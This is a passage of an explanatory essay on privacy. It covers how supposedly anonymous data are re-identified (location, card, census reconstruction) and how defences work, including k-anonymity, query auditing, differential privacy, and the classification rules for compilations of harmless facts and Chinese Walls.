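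Location data can also identify people. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of phone locations for 1.5 million people, recorded hourly and to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a time and a place, were enough to single out 95% of them. The share varies between populations. In phone data from Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) found that four points single out nearly 75% of users, and that additional points raise the share only to about 80%. The paper suggests that people there may make fewer calls and so leave fewer traces. Larger datasets do not solve the problem either, according to a 2021 modelling study, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*.

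*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) used three months of card transactions by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, with no names or account numbers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cardholder in 1,000 visits a particular bakery on a particular day. Knowing of that visit narrows the 1.1 million people to 1,100, and knowing of an equally rare visit to a restaurant the next day narrows them to about one. Real shopping habits overlap more than this, because people who live near the bakery also tend to eat nearby. In the study, knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of cardholders. Adding an approximate price raised the share who could be singled out by 22% on average.

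The usual remedy is to make the data coarser. The researchers merged shops into groups of 350, days into periods of 15, and prices into wide ranges, so that a payment of $15.13 was recorded only as between $5 and $16. Four purchases were then enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but ten were still enough to single out more than 80%. Coarsening makes each purchase less informative, but an attacker can compensate by learning about more purchases.

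In the card study, a person counts as "reidentified" when only one record fits the known purchases. The location study's 95% also measures uniqueness, so neither figure measures how often attackers have named people. The attacker must already know where the target was on several occasions and that the target is in the data. That may be difficult for a stranger, but a spouse or a colleague could know far more than four such facts.

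### A gate that checks the type of each item

The HIPAA safe-harbor list is largely a response to attacks like Sweeney's. Besides names and photographs, a hospital must remove fax numbers, email addresses, Social Security and medical record numbers, licence plates, device serial numbers, web and IP addresses, and fingerprints. It must also reduce admission and discharge dates to the year and put everyone aged 90 or over into one group.

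This works well for the attributes it targets. The smallest three-digit ZIP area that a hospital may name has just over 20,000 residents. Dividing them by sex and about 90 years of age leaves an average of about 110 people in each combination. Golle's results support using birth year instead of birth date, since birth year, sex and even the full ZIP code together uniquely identify only 0.2% of people. El Emam and colleagues point out that the Massachusetts claims database would have failed the test on both birth dates and ZIP codes.

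The list does not mention diagnoses, operations, medicines, ethnicity or the number of a patient's children. Its last entry covers "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", but neither having five children nor having diabetes is unique. Such attributes become identifying as they accumulate. Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. Their abstract extends the figure to all Americans. The attributes included full birth dates and ZIP codes, so the estimate does not test safe-harbor data, but it does show how quickly added attributes can distinguish people even in a large population.

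El Emam and colleagues note that the Netflix data would also have failed the safe-harbor standard because they included dates. But deleting every date would not have made the data anonymous. An attacker who believed a subscriber had rated eight particular films outside the 500 most rated, and was right about six, could still have singled out 84% of subscribers. The remaining identifiers were the films themselves, and removing those too would have left nothing to publish.

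### Hiding people in groups

k-anonymity, the standard that the two hospitals in Alice's case met, checks combinations instead of types. The publisher decides which attributes an attacker might know, and then blurs or deletes values until every combination of them occurs in at least k records. The following invented table is k-anonymous with k = 3.

| Decade of birth | ZIP codes | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
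| 1960s | 02130–02139 | Asthma |
| 1960s | 02130–02139 | Diabetes |
| 1960s | 02130–02139 | Depression |
| 1980s | 02140–02149 | HIV |
| 1980s | 02140–02149 | HIV |
| 1980s | 02140–02149 | HIV |

Someone who knows that a neighbour in the table was born in 1964 and lives in 02139 can narrow the neighbour's diagnosis down to three. If the neighbour was born in 1985 and lives in 02142, all three matching rows list HIV, so the attacker learns the diagnosis without knowing which row is the neighbour's. Background knowledge can also narrow the possibilities in the first group, since someone who has seen the neighbour run marathons and eat cake freely may rule out asthma and diabetes, perhaps wrongly.

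A publisher can require several different diagnoses in each group, but that does not help when a patient appears in two tables. Alice's employer found her diagnosis by intersecting two lists that were each varied enough. A rough calculation shows how often this should work. Suppose there are 100 equally common diagnoses, and each hospital hides a patient among k − 1 others with random diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis remains possible only if it appears in both groups. The expected number of wrong diagnoses that remain is then about

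(k − 1)² / 100

For k = 4 this is 0.09, and the true diagnosis is the only one common to both tables about 92% of the time. With k = 11, either table alone would leave about ten possible diagnoses, but the true one would still be the only one common to both about 40% of the time. In practice, widespread conditions such as high blood pressure would appear in both groups more often than rarer ones, so the method would fail somewhat less often than these figures.

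A single hospital can cause the same problem by publishing its table twice. Suppose the first version gives exact ZIP codes but only the decade of birth, and the second gives exact birth years but wide ZIP areas. If only one patient has a certain rare disease, anyone can match that patient's rows in the two versions and recover both the exact ZIP code and birth year.

k-anonymity therefore checks combinations within a table but remains a stateless gate from one table to the next. A hospital could keep a record of its own releases and test each new table against them. It could not do so for another hospital's tables, particularly those that do not exist yet.

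The publisher also has to decide in advance what an attacker might know, which is harder for long records. Age and postal code are reasonable guesses for a table of patients, but in a set of film ratings, any film might be the one that a subscriber mentioned at work. Narayanan and Shmatikov found that for most Netflix subscribers, no other subscriber had a set of films even half similar to theirs, by a measure that ignored ratings and dates. Making such records identical in groups of k would require deleting most of what made the data worth publishing.

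### How often attackers succeed

All these methods show what an attacker could do, but defenders of anonymization reply that successful attacks on properly prepared data are rare. Their best evidence is a review by El Emam and colleagues, who screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks that had re-identified people. On average, these attacks identified 26% of the records, or 34% in the health data. Only two of the 14 involved data de-identified to a recognised standard. In one, British researchers matched census records against a household survey and found 219 unique matches, eight of which the review lists as confirmed. In the other, a study for HHS correctly identified 2 of 15,000 patients in safe-harbor data, or 0.013%.

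The 26% average deserves little weight because it combines attempts to identify as many people as possible with attempts to find just one. El Emam and colleagues count the Massachusetts case as one success in 135,000 records, although Sweeney was looking only for the governor and found him. At the other extreme, an expert witness in an Illinois court case identified 18 of 20 patients from their cancer type, ZIP code and date of diagnosis, and the state health department confirmed the results. El Emam and colleagues warn that many of the studies were small and that unpublished attacks could raise or lower the average.

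The 0.013% figure is more informative because it comes from a sizeable sample with confirmed identities, and it shows that following the list can make a great difference. Still, with only two successes, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.002% and 0.05%, and the figure applies only to one attacker's methods and sources. The review says that the evidence is too thin to judge how well de-identification works. Its researchers, El Emam and colleagues, also have an interest in the question. They disclosed in a *Correction* (2015) that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four consult on de-identification.

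The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, made a similar defence after the genome study. Its *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* (2013) accepts Sweeney's results but argues that they do not discredit de-identification itself. This is partly right, because the genome profiles contained full birth dates and ZIP codes, which a careful publisher would have removed. But the organisations behind the failed releases had generally believed that their data were safe, and a de-identification standard protects people only if the organisations holding their data apply it.

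The share of people an attacker can identify also depends on what other information the attacker has, so a dataset has no single re-identification rate. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* (2012) describes the preparation of insurance claims from 113,000 patients for a public contest. The paper reports that one simulated attack on the final data could correctly identify 0.84% of patients, or about 950 people. An attacker who instead matched the data to California voter lists would be expected to identify 0.0005%, or less than one person.

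Attacks continued after the 2011 review. Rocher and colleagues list several, including one in 2016 where journalists identified politicians in the supposedly anonymous browsing histories of 3 million Germans. The Australian health department released de-identified medical records for 10% of the population, and researchers re-identified patients six weeks later. In *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 30 successful attacks published between 2011 and 2016, across all kinds of data. But they found so few descriptions of attempts on patient data in literature up to November 2024 that they had to widen their search to other fields. They know of no standardised method for measuring the risk comprehensively.

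A shortage of published attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks in the 2011 review, and they publish to demonstrate a weakness. Someone who profits from an identification has reason to keep quiet. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry, and such a case would seldom appear in a journal. The confirmed matches show that re-identification works on poorly prepared data, and the HHS study suggests that it is much harder on safe-harbor data. Neither gives a reliable estimate of how often re-identification happens in practice.

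Controlling who can use the data avoids some of this uncertainty. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) found no further re-identification methods in the academic literature for settings where custodians admit only approved researchers and prevent them from linking the data to other sources. This matters especially for doctors' notes, because language models can infer identities from details that a list of identifiers misses. A custodian can go further and release only totals and averages, but the US Census Bureau has found that someone can reconstruct individual records from enough published totals.

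## Recovering private data from permitted answers

A personnel system might refuse to show anyone's salary but still report totals, averages and counts for groups of employees. Denning and Schlorer warn in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even innocuous-looking statistics contain "small vestiges" of the data behind them, and that someone who combines enough statistics can infer facts about one person.

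### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose a department of ten people has an annual payroll of $812,000 in March. Maria leaves in April, and the payroll falls to $741,000. Nobody else joins or leaves, and nobody's pay changes. Anyone who has both totals can subtract them and learn that Maria earned $71,000. Neither total reveals her salary on its own, and the April total doesn't include it.

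Refusing questions about small groups would not protect Maria, because the two groups have ten and nine members, and a minimum high enough to exclude them would exclude many ordinary departments. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that minimum sizes fail for almost all databases. It uses the example of an invented college with 12 employees, where the database refuses any question about fewer than two people. The database also has to refuse questions about more than ten people, because otherwise a user could ask for the total of all 12 salaries, then the total of all but one, and subtract to find the remaining person's salary.

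Dodd is the college's only female professor of computer science. The database therefore refuses to total the salaries of female computer science professors, but it answers these two questions:

| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |

The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000. Subtracting the head counts confirms that it belongs to a single person.

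This pair of questions works only for Dodd, but Denning and colleagues also describe a "general tracker", a single group that exposes anybody in the database. If the database holds n people and the minimum group size is k, the tracker can be any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members. For any group C that is too small to ask about,

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)

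The two groups being added include every person once and the members of C a second time, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. Let T be the seven men and C be Dodd. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, and the women, who already include Dodd, earn $90,000. The database won't total all 12 salaries, but the user can add the men's total to the women's to get $194,000. Dodd's salary is therefore $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

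Trackers are easy to find. In a company of 1,000 people with a minimum group size of 10, any group of 20 to 980 people can serve as one. Raising the minimum helps little. A general tracker can exist until the minimum reaches a quarter of the database, and a version that uses two groups can work up to a third. At that point the database refuses about two thirds of all group sizes. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe size limits may make a database useless for statistics without protecting the people in it.

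The access controls of the time could not help either. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton pointed out in *Secure Databases* (1979) that even sophisticated ones did not track "a history of information already given out". No such stateless gate could block the April payroll without also blocking every other payroll.

### Refusing a question because of earlier answers

Query auditing lets the gate take earlier answers into account. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, describes a form in which the auditor records every question and answer, and refuses a new question if the answer would reveal a secret when combined with the earlier ones. If it had released the March payroll, it would refuse to release April's.

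For totals of salaries, the check is routine algebra. Each answered question gives an equation whose unknowns are the salaries, and the auditor tests whether the equations together determine any one salary. Twelve independent equations would determine all 12 salaries at the college, so the auditor can answer at most 11 independent questions. After that, it can answer only questions whose answers the user could already calculate from earlier ones.

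The check is much harder when the secrets are yes-or-no facts. Let w, x, y and z be 1 for each of four employees who has taken sick leave for depression and 0 for each who has not, and suppose the database has given these answers:

x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

These equations would have many solutions if the unknowns could be any numbers, as salaries nearly can. But here each unknown is either 0 or 1. The last two equations give x = y, so the first becomes 2x + w = 1, which means x must be 0 and w must be 1. Then y is 0 and z is 1, so three harmless-looking counts reveal the values for all four people.

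Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that this check is coNP-complete in general, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. They also proposed a stricter test that is easier to run. It approves a set of questions if every person has a counterpart with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same questions. Swapping the two values would leave every answer unchanged, so no one can tell from the answers who has which. With this test, the auditor refuses some safe questions.

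### What a refusal reveals

An auditor that correctly judges which answers are safe can still leak secrets through its refusals. Shmatikov gives an example due to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Suppose three employees received bonuses totalling $15,000, and a user who knows this total asks for the largest bonus. If the largest is $7,000, the auditor can safely answer, because the user would not know who received it or how the other two shared the remaining $8,000. The answer is unsafe only if the largest is $5,000, because then all three bonuses must be $5,000. The auditor refuses only in that case, so its refusal reveals all three bonuses.

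Refusals can also leak ordinary salaries, without a coincidence as unusual as three equal bonuses. Suppose everyone in a company earns a different amount, and a user learns that the highest salary among Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev is $120,000. The user then asks for the highest among Ann, Ben and Carla. If one of them earns $120,000, the auditor can safely repeat that figure. If not, a true answer would reveal that Dev earns $120,000, so the auditor refuses, and the user learns the same thing from the refusal. In a company of 1,000 people, a user who divided the staff at random into 250 groups of four and asked both questions about each group would learn the exact salaries of about 60 people.

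A refusal can expose several people at once when the possible values have known limits. In another of Nissim's examples, test scores lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone narrow a score to a range of one point. A user asks for the sum of the first two scores, and the auditor refuses. The user can then infer that either both scores are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user next asks for the sum of the second and third scores and gets 50, so the second score can't be 99 or more. The first two scores are therefore at most 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

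Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable Auditing*, solved this by basing the auditor's decision only on the new question and the earlier questions and answers, without consulting the secret data. The user has the same information and could have predicted any refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing about the data. To be safe, such an auditor must refuse whenever the new answer would be revealing under any set of salaries consistent with the earlier answers.

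In the example with Dev, it must always refuse to give the highest salary among the other three, although the answer would be harmless three times in four. With yes-or-no data it can hardly answer anything, because a count for any group might include everybody or nobody, and either result would reveal every member's value. Kenthapadi and colleagues also proposed a looser standard, which allows an answer to slightly change how probable a user thinks each value is.

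If the auditor keeps a separate history for each user, two colleagues can get around it by having one ask for the March payroll and the other for April's. To prevent this, the auditor has to treat all users as one, so everyone at the college shares the same 11 questions for as long as the data stay the same. A careless user could use up all 11 on information nobody needs. Companies that try to link an AI user's requests across several accounts face a similar problem.

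Even a shared history leaves out what users know from elsewhere. The total of two people's salaries looks safe to an auditor, but each of the two can subtract their own salary and learn the other's.

### How much noise a database needs

Instead of refusing questions, a database can answer all of them slightly wrongly. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, proved how wrong the answers must be. Their database holds one secret bit for each of n people,

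d = (d₁, …, dₙ), with each dᵢ equal to 0 or 1

A user can ask about any group S of people. The true answer is the number of people in S whose value is one, and the database may return any answer within E of that number.

Suppose a user asks how many people in each possible group have a 1, and the database answers each question to within E of the true count. Any list of bits c that also fits every answer to within E differs from the true list d in at most 4E places. The people who have a 1 in d but a 0 in c form one of the groups the user asked about. The true count for that group is its size, and the count according to c is zero. Both are within E of the database's answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning applies to people who have a 0 in d and a 1 in c, which makes at most 4E differences in all. If a hospital with 10,000 patients answered every question to within 20,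 someone could recover at least 9,920 diagnoses.

There are 2ⁿ possible groups, far too many to ask about, so the result that matters in practice is another one from the same paper:

if E = o(√n), an efficient algorithm recovers all but o(n) of the bits

If the error grows more slowly than the square root of n, the number of people in the database, an attacker can recover nearly the whole database with high probability by asking somewhat more than n questions about random groups and doing a manageable amount of computing. The theorem holds however the database chooses its errors, so changing the form of the noise doesn't prevent the attack if the errors stay that small.

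Errors of about √n do little damage to statistics on large populations. For a million people, the error is about 1,000, or 0.1%, but an error that size would make a count for a single street useless. The theorem also assumes that users can ask about any group, while statistical agencies mostly publish fixed tables of ages, sexes and places. The US Census Bureau has tested on its own data whether such tables allow reconstruction.

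### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, most of them for individual blocks, which can have as few as one resident. To protect privacy, it swapped some households between places before making the tables, and otherwise relied on publishing only totals. It was much stricter about individual records, releasing only a 10% sample and naming no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

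In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to rebuild a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million people counted. The simplest cases can be worked out by hand. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, the race table shows a single white resident, the table of white residents by sex and age shows a man aged 25 to 29, and the ethnicity table shows no Hispanic residents. For larger blocks, Abowd and colleagues treated each published count as an equation and had software search for a set of records that satisfied all the equations.

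Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to earlier versions of this work, arguing that practically infinitely many reconstructions fit the tables and that each assigns different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues answer by calculating the most that any two reconstructions of a block can differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they cannot differ at all, so only one set of records fits the tables. Without two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people in such blocks was 83 million. An attacker can check whether a block has only one reconstruction without confidential data.

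Muralidhar's objection therefore fails for almost a third of the population if ages are grouped into bands, such as 30 to 34. It is stronger for exact ages, which the block tables give only up to 21. The reconstruction matched people's real census responses in 91.9% of cases by age band, but only 46.6% by exact age.

The reconstructed records have no names. Abowd and colleagues attached names by matching block, sex and age against commercial lists from about 2010, then checked whether the race and ethnicity in the matched record agreed with the person's real response. Race and ethnicity agreed for 68 million people, or 41.2% of those matched. Critics, including Ruggles and Van Riper, replied that simple guessing does about as well. Abowd and colleagues tested two ways of guessing, one that always picks the most common race and ethnicity in the block and one that picks at random in proportion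 to the block's population.

| Method | Correct among everyone matched | Correct among the most exposed people matched |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Guessing the commonest in the block | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Guessing in proportion | 39.9% | 20.9% |

The critics are right about the country as a whole, where always guessing the most common group does slightly better than the attack. But this average mostly measures how alike neighbours are. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are white, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is white, and the guess would be just as accurate if that resident had never filled in the census form. Abowd and colleagues do not count such a guess as a breach of confidentiality.

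The most exposed people are those whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in their block, who are the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose block has only one possible reconstruction. Guessing their race or ethnicity from their neighbours usually fails, but the attack succeeds because the tables include their own responses. Its success on this group is therefore the better test of whether the tables reveal private data, and leaves little doubt that they do.

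The size of the leak is less certain. The group contains 3.4 million people, but an attacker would need everyone's correct address, sex and age to look for them all. Abowd and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who matched 2.4 million of them and correctly inferred race and ethnicity for 2.3 million. Swapping had evidently protected most of the others. The attacker with commercial lists made correct inferences for 560,000. Neighbours can also often see a person's race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues say that similar attacks might reveal an adopted child or a breach of a lease's occupancy limit, but did not try to recover such facts.

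For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced its old protections with a system based on differential privacy. When Abowd and colleagues applied that system to the 2010 data, the share of correct matches among the most exposed people fell to about 22%, roughly the same as guessing in proportion. Swapping half of all households left that share above 76% and made most statistics far less accurate than the new system did. Withholding risky figures under the 1980 census rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts.

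All of these researchers worked for the Bureau or its contractors, and they defend in their paper a decision the Bureau had already made. Critics still dispute whether the 2020 statistics are accurate enough. Outsiders can check the reconstruction, because the Bureau has published the code and data for it, but few can check the comparison with confidential responses.

### Differential privacy and its budget

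Auditors and minimum group sizes both start from a list of things that must not leak. Differential privacy instead starts from an exact definition of privacy, an approach that Dwork, in *Ask a Better Question, Get a Better Answer*, traces to cryptography. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except for one person's record. A randomised method M of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible results,

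P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R)

When ε is small, every result is almost as likely with one version of a person's record as with another, so it can reveal little about which version is real. Suppose an employer knows everybody else's record and thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice has diabetes. An answer with ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most 52.5%, and an answer with ε = 1 to at most 73%. These limits hold whatever else the employer knows, a guarantee that no auditor can make.

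The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the most that one person could change the answer. If the company counts any salary over $200,000 as $200,000, one person can change a payroll total by at most that much, and the standard Laplace mechanism with ε = 1 gives a typical error of about $283,000. The difference between the March and April payrolls then has a typical error of $400,000, which hides Maria's $71,000. This noise also makes the total for a ten-person department useless. For a company with 20,000 employees and a payroll of $1.6 billion, the typical error is less than 0.02% of the total.

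Repeated questions wear the protection down. If a user asks the same question many times, the errors tend to cancel out in the average. Differential privacy measures this loss exactly. For answers with independent noise the probabilities multiply, and since e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂), the values of ε add up:

total ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ

The custodian can therefore set a total in advance, called the privacy budget, and divide it among the questions. The typical errors below are for a budget of 1 divided equally among questions that each ask how many people have some condition.

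| Number of questions | ε for each question | Typical error in each count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 14,142 |

An error of 141 hardly matters if the count is 50,000, but it makes a count of 30 meaningless. If the custodian ignored the budget and gave each of 100 questions an ε of 1, a user could ask for the same count 100 times and average the answers, reducing the typical error from 1.4 to 0.14. The user could then round the average to get the exact count, and subtract one count from another as with the payroll.

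More refined methods make the error grow more slowly with the number of questions. According to *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy Preserving Data Analysis*, independent noise can give excellent accuracy as long as there are fewer questions than people in the database. But Dinur and Nissim's theorem still applies, so no method can keep the data private while answering very many questions about arbitrary groups with very small errors.

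The budget avoids some of the auditor's difficulties. The custodian only has to add up the values of ε, not work out what the answers jointly imply, which Kleinberg and colleagues proved intractable. A refusal when the budget runs out reveals nothing about the data, because it depends only on how much users have asked. Collusion is still a problem. If ten users with a budget of ε = 1 each pool their answers, the guarantee against the group is only ε = 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. A shared budget prevents this, but the first users can exhaust it.

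### Why no release can prevent every inference

The definition guarantees only that one person's record makes little difference, which may seem modest. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger goal, that access to a database should not let anyone learn more about a person than they could have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can achieve this against every kind of auxiliary information.

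Suppose someone knows that Anna, a nurse, earns exactly $4,000 more than the average nurse in her city, but doesn't know the average. Once a survey reports that the average is $68,000, that person can work out that Anna earns $72,000. This is true even if Anna never took part in the survey, so removing her record could not have protected her.

The general proof works much like the earlier example of the merger, in which neither of two bits revealed anything without the other. If a release is useful, it must contain something that the recipient could not have predicted. Call that w, and let s be a secret about Anna. There is then a possible piece of auxiliary information,

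z = s XOR w

that reveals almost nothing about s by itself but reveals s to anyone who also has the release. (The full proof has to process w first, because what a release contains is not perfectly random.) The auxiliary information in the proof is artificial, but the case of Anna shows that the problem can also arise naturally. A gate that had to prevent every such inference would have to withhold everything informative.

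Differential privacy assures people only that taking part in a survey or study will make little difference to them. It does not stop a survey from revealing the average wage of nurses, or a medical study from showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may use the medical study to raise a smoker's premium, but it could do so whether or not that smoker took part.

### Personal data and dangerous knowledge

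Differential privacy's guarantee does not carry over to dangerous knowledge, because it hides what one record contributes and preserves what many records have in common. That suits a medical survey, where one patient's diagnosis is private and the general finding is useful. With dangerous knowledge, the general finding is the hazard. How a toxin works or how a piece of software fails is not a fact about any one person, and it stays true if any one document is removed from a library.

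Suppose a company trains a language model on scientific papers with differential privacy, treating each paper as one record with ε = 0.1. If 50 papers give the same temperature for a dangerous reaction, the guarantee ensures that removing one of them changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. Removing all 50 can change it by a factor of up to 148, because the values add up to ε = 5. The model can therefore learn the temperature, just as a differentially private medical study can still show that smoking causes cancer. The method would tend to hide a detail that appeared in only one paper, whether the detail was dangerous or harmless.

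Setting ε low enough to cover all 50 papers would also keep the model from learning most other things that 50 papers agree on. Adding noise directly to an answer has a similar drawback. A hospital can change a count by 14 patients and still give researchers a good estimate, because they only need the total. But a chemist with a legitimate reason to ask about the reaction needs the same temperature as someone who means harm, so an error large enough to prevent the harm would also make the answer useless to the chemist.

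## How secrecy rules handle compilations of harmless facts

Adding noise would make most military secrets useless to the people who need them, so governments restrict who may read the secrets instead. Officials label each document according to the damage its release could do, and employees may read only what their clearance covers. This system works like a stateless gate because each document is labeled separately. American officials have disagreed since at least the 1950s about how to label a collection of individually harmless facts.

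### Labels that combine

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) sets out the mathematics of such labels. A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a file or person labelled B, and A ⊕ B is the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B. If the labels are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, A ⊕ B is the higher of A and B, so a report that draws on a confidential document and a secret one is secret.

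Labels can also be sets. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, a file that joins medical and financial data gets the label {medical, financial}, and only people cleared for both may read it. The whole can therefore have a higher label than either part. But the model also requires that

if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C

so anyone who may read the medical file and the financial file may also read the two joined together. If both parts are unclassified, so is the whole. A lattice, as mathematicians call labels ordered in this way, cannot express the rule that a person may have either part but not both.

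Denning's requirement makes sense because a program could copy one file, then the other, and then combine the copies, with every step permitted. Giving people both parts but forbidding them to have the combination would therefore achieve little. To protect the combination, the owner has to withhold one of the parts or track who has received which.

### Keeping one piece secret

Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, argues for withholding at least one part of any compilation that would reveal a secret. Quist was a classification officer at a federal nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and relied on what the Department of Energy's classifiers call the keystone principle, which holds that a compilation can be secret only if at least one of its parts is secret. Under this principle, if unclassified parts together reveal a secret, an official has mislabelled a part.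 Classifying only the compilation would not help, because an adversary could collect the parts independently.

Quist also argues that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. This argument is weaker, because a combination can do more damage than the sum of what its items do separately. In the merger example, two bits that revealed nothing separately revealed everything together. The keystone principle still works there, since keeping either bit secret protects the merger. It is the same policy as always blocking the rarest piece of a harmful combination, which has little downside when few innocent people need that piece.

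When all the pieces are alike, protecting a compilation requires classifying many of them. Quist cites a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody had settled whether 23 locations were classified, or 499. Each location is as informative as the next, so there is no key one to withhold. For production records that together reveal a sensitive total, a 1959 bulletin of the Atomic Energy Commission recommended classifying so many individual records that nobody could collect enough of the rest to reveal the total. If an outsider could safely have at most 300 of 1,000 records, the agency would have to classify the other 700.

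Quist considered assigning numbers to the damage that disclosure would cause. If a confidential item does 1 unit of damage and a secret item does 100, a collection of 100 different confidential items should be secret. Quist found this sound in theory but unworkable, because an employee cleared only for confidential material could read one report with 60 such items and another with 50, and would then have secret knowledge without having opened a secret document. It's also unclear what the security department should do about that employee. The items also have to differ in substance, since a hundred passwords to one computer are hardly more dangerous than one.

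### The aggregation problem in databases

Computer scientists encountered the same difficulty in multilevel databases, which serve users with different clearances. They call it the aggregation problem, in which a collection of data needs a higher classification label than any item in it. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes collections that link different kinds of data from collections of many items of the same kind.

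Links between harmless facts are fairly easy to protect. A company may consider a list of its employees' names and a list of salaries each harmless on its own, but not the information about who earns what. The database designer can protect that link by putting the salaries in a separate table that also identifies the employees, and giving that table a higher classification label.

Each entry in an intelligence agency's phone book is unclassified, because staff have to give out their numbers, but the whole book is classified. Reports of faults on a communications network raise the same problem. An adversary can do little with news of one or two broken circuits, but a full list may show that the network temporarily depends on a single line. Ashby and colleagues found no general solution for such cases, and they report that some researchers consider the classification policies themselves unsound.

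There are several partial remedies for a compilation that is more sensitive than its individual entries. Giving every entry in a phone book the label of the whole book would shut out people who need only one number. An operator could give out numbers one at a time to callers who seem legitimate, but this is practical only if there are few calls. For a database of 1,000 records in which more than 300 together are sensitive, the designer could divide the records into ten equal blocks and let each user read three. Every user would lose access to 700 records, some of which they may need for their work, and two users with no blocks in common could still pool 600.

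A stateful gate can be more flexible. In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) proposed letting a database's owner define a secret and limit how much of it each user may see. According to Ashby and colleagues, the system records which entries a user has read, so an entry read twice counts only once. The system also covers other routes to the same data. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a limit on the list of people in the building must also apply to the list for the division. The method resembles query auditing, and Ashby and colleagues note that it works only for databases with a single table.

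Someone still has to choose the limit, which is hard without knowing what the collection would reveal. The phone book might expose the agency's total staff, the size of one office or the names of some specialists. A limit of 300 entries could hide the total, but it would not hide an office of 12 people. The US Army had a similar problem with a list of its units. Each entry was unclassified, but officials found it hard to say how many could appear together. Such a list can show fighting strength directly through combat units, and perhaps indirectly through communications units.

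### A wall that depends on what a person has read

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a stateful gate for financial firms, where an analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitor. The firm files its documents by company and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. An analyst may at first read about any company, but once they have read about one, they may not read about another in the same class.

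| Request from a new analyst, in order | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | Allowed | The analyst has read nothing yet |
| Bank A | Allowed | It does not compete with Oil Company A |
| Oil Company B | Refused | The analyst has read about its competitor |

A colleague who started with Oil Company B could read that company's file but not Oil Company A's. The two analysts have different access to the same documents only because of what each has already read. To apply the rule, the computer keeps a table of who has read what.

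Fixed labels can only imitate this. With three industries of three companies each, managers could assign every analyst one of the 27 permitted combinations of one company per industry in advance, but the analysts could then no longer choose their own. If an analyst fell ill, the labels would not show whether a replacement had already read about a competitor.

Under the wall, a firm that covers five competing car makers needs at least five analysts, and even five may be too few. If each reads about a different car maker but all choose Oil Company A, none of them may read about Oil Company B.

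Two analysts can also defeat the wall together, perhaps by accident. An analyst who has read about Oil Company A might copy a detail into Bank A's file, where a colleague who works on Bank A and Oil Company B would find it. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid analysts to write in one company's file while they can read another company's undisguised data. An analyst who has read about a bank and an oil company cannot write in either file. Sandhu (1992) objected in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that the model was too restrictive for practical use.

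The wall suits a firm that can identify its analysts and list the forbidden combinations. It is based only on what an analyst has read on the firm's computer, so it misses anything the analyst has heard in conversation. It helps little with documents that a government releases to the public, because anyone can pass them on and the relevant history includes everything anyone has published.

### Classifying the compilation itself

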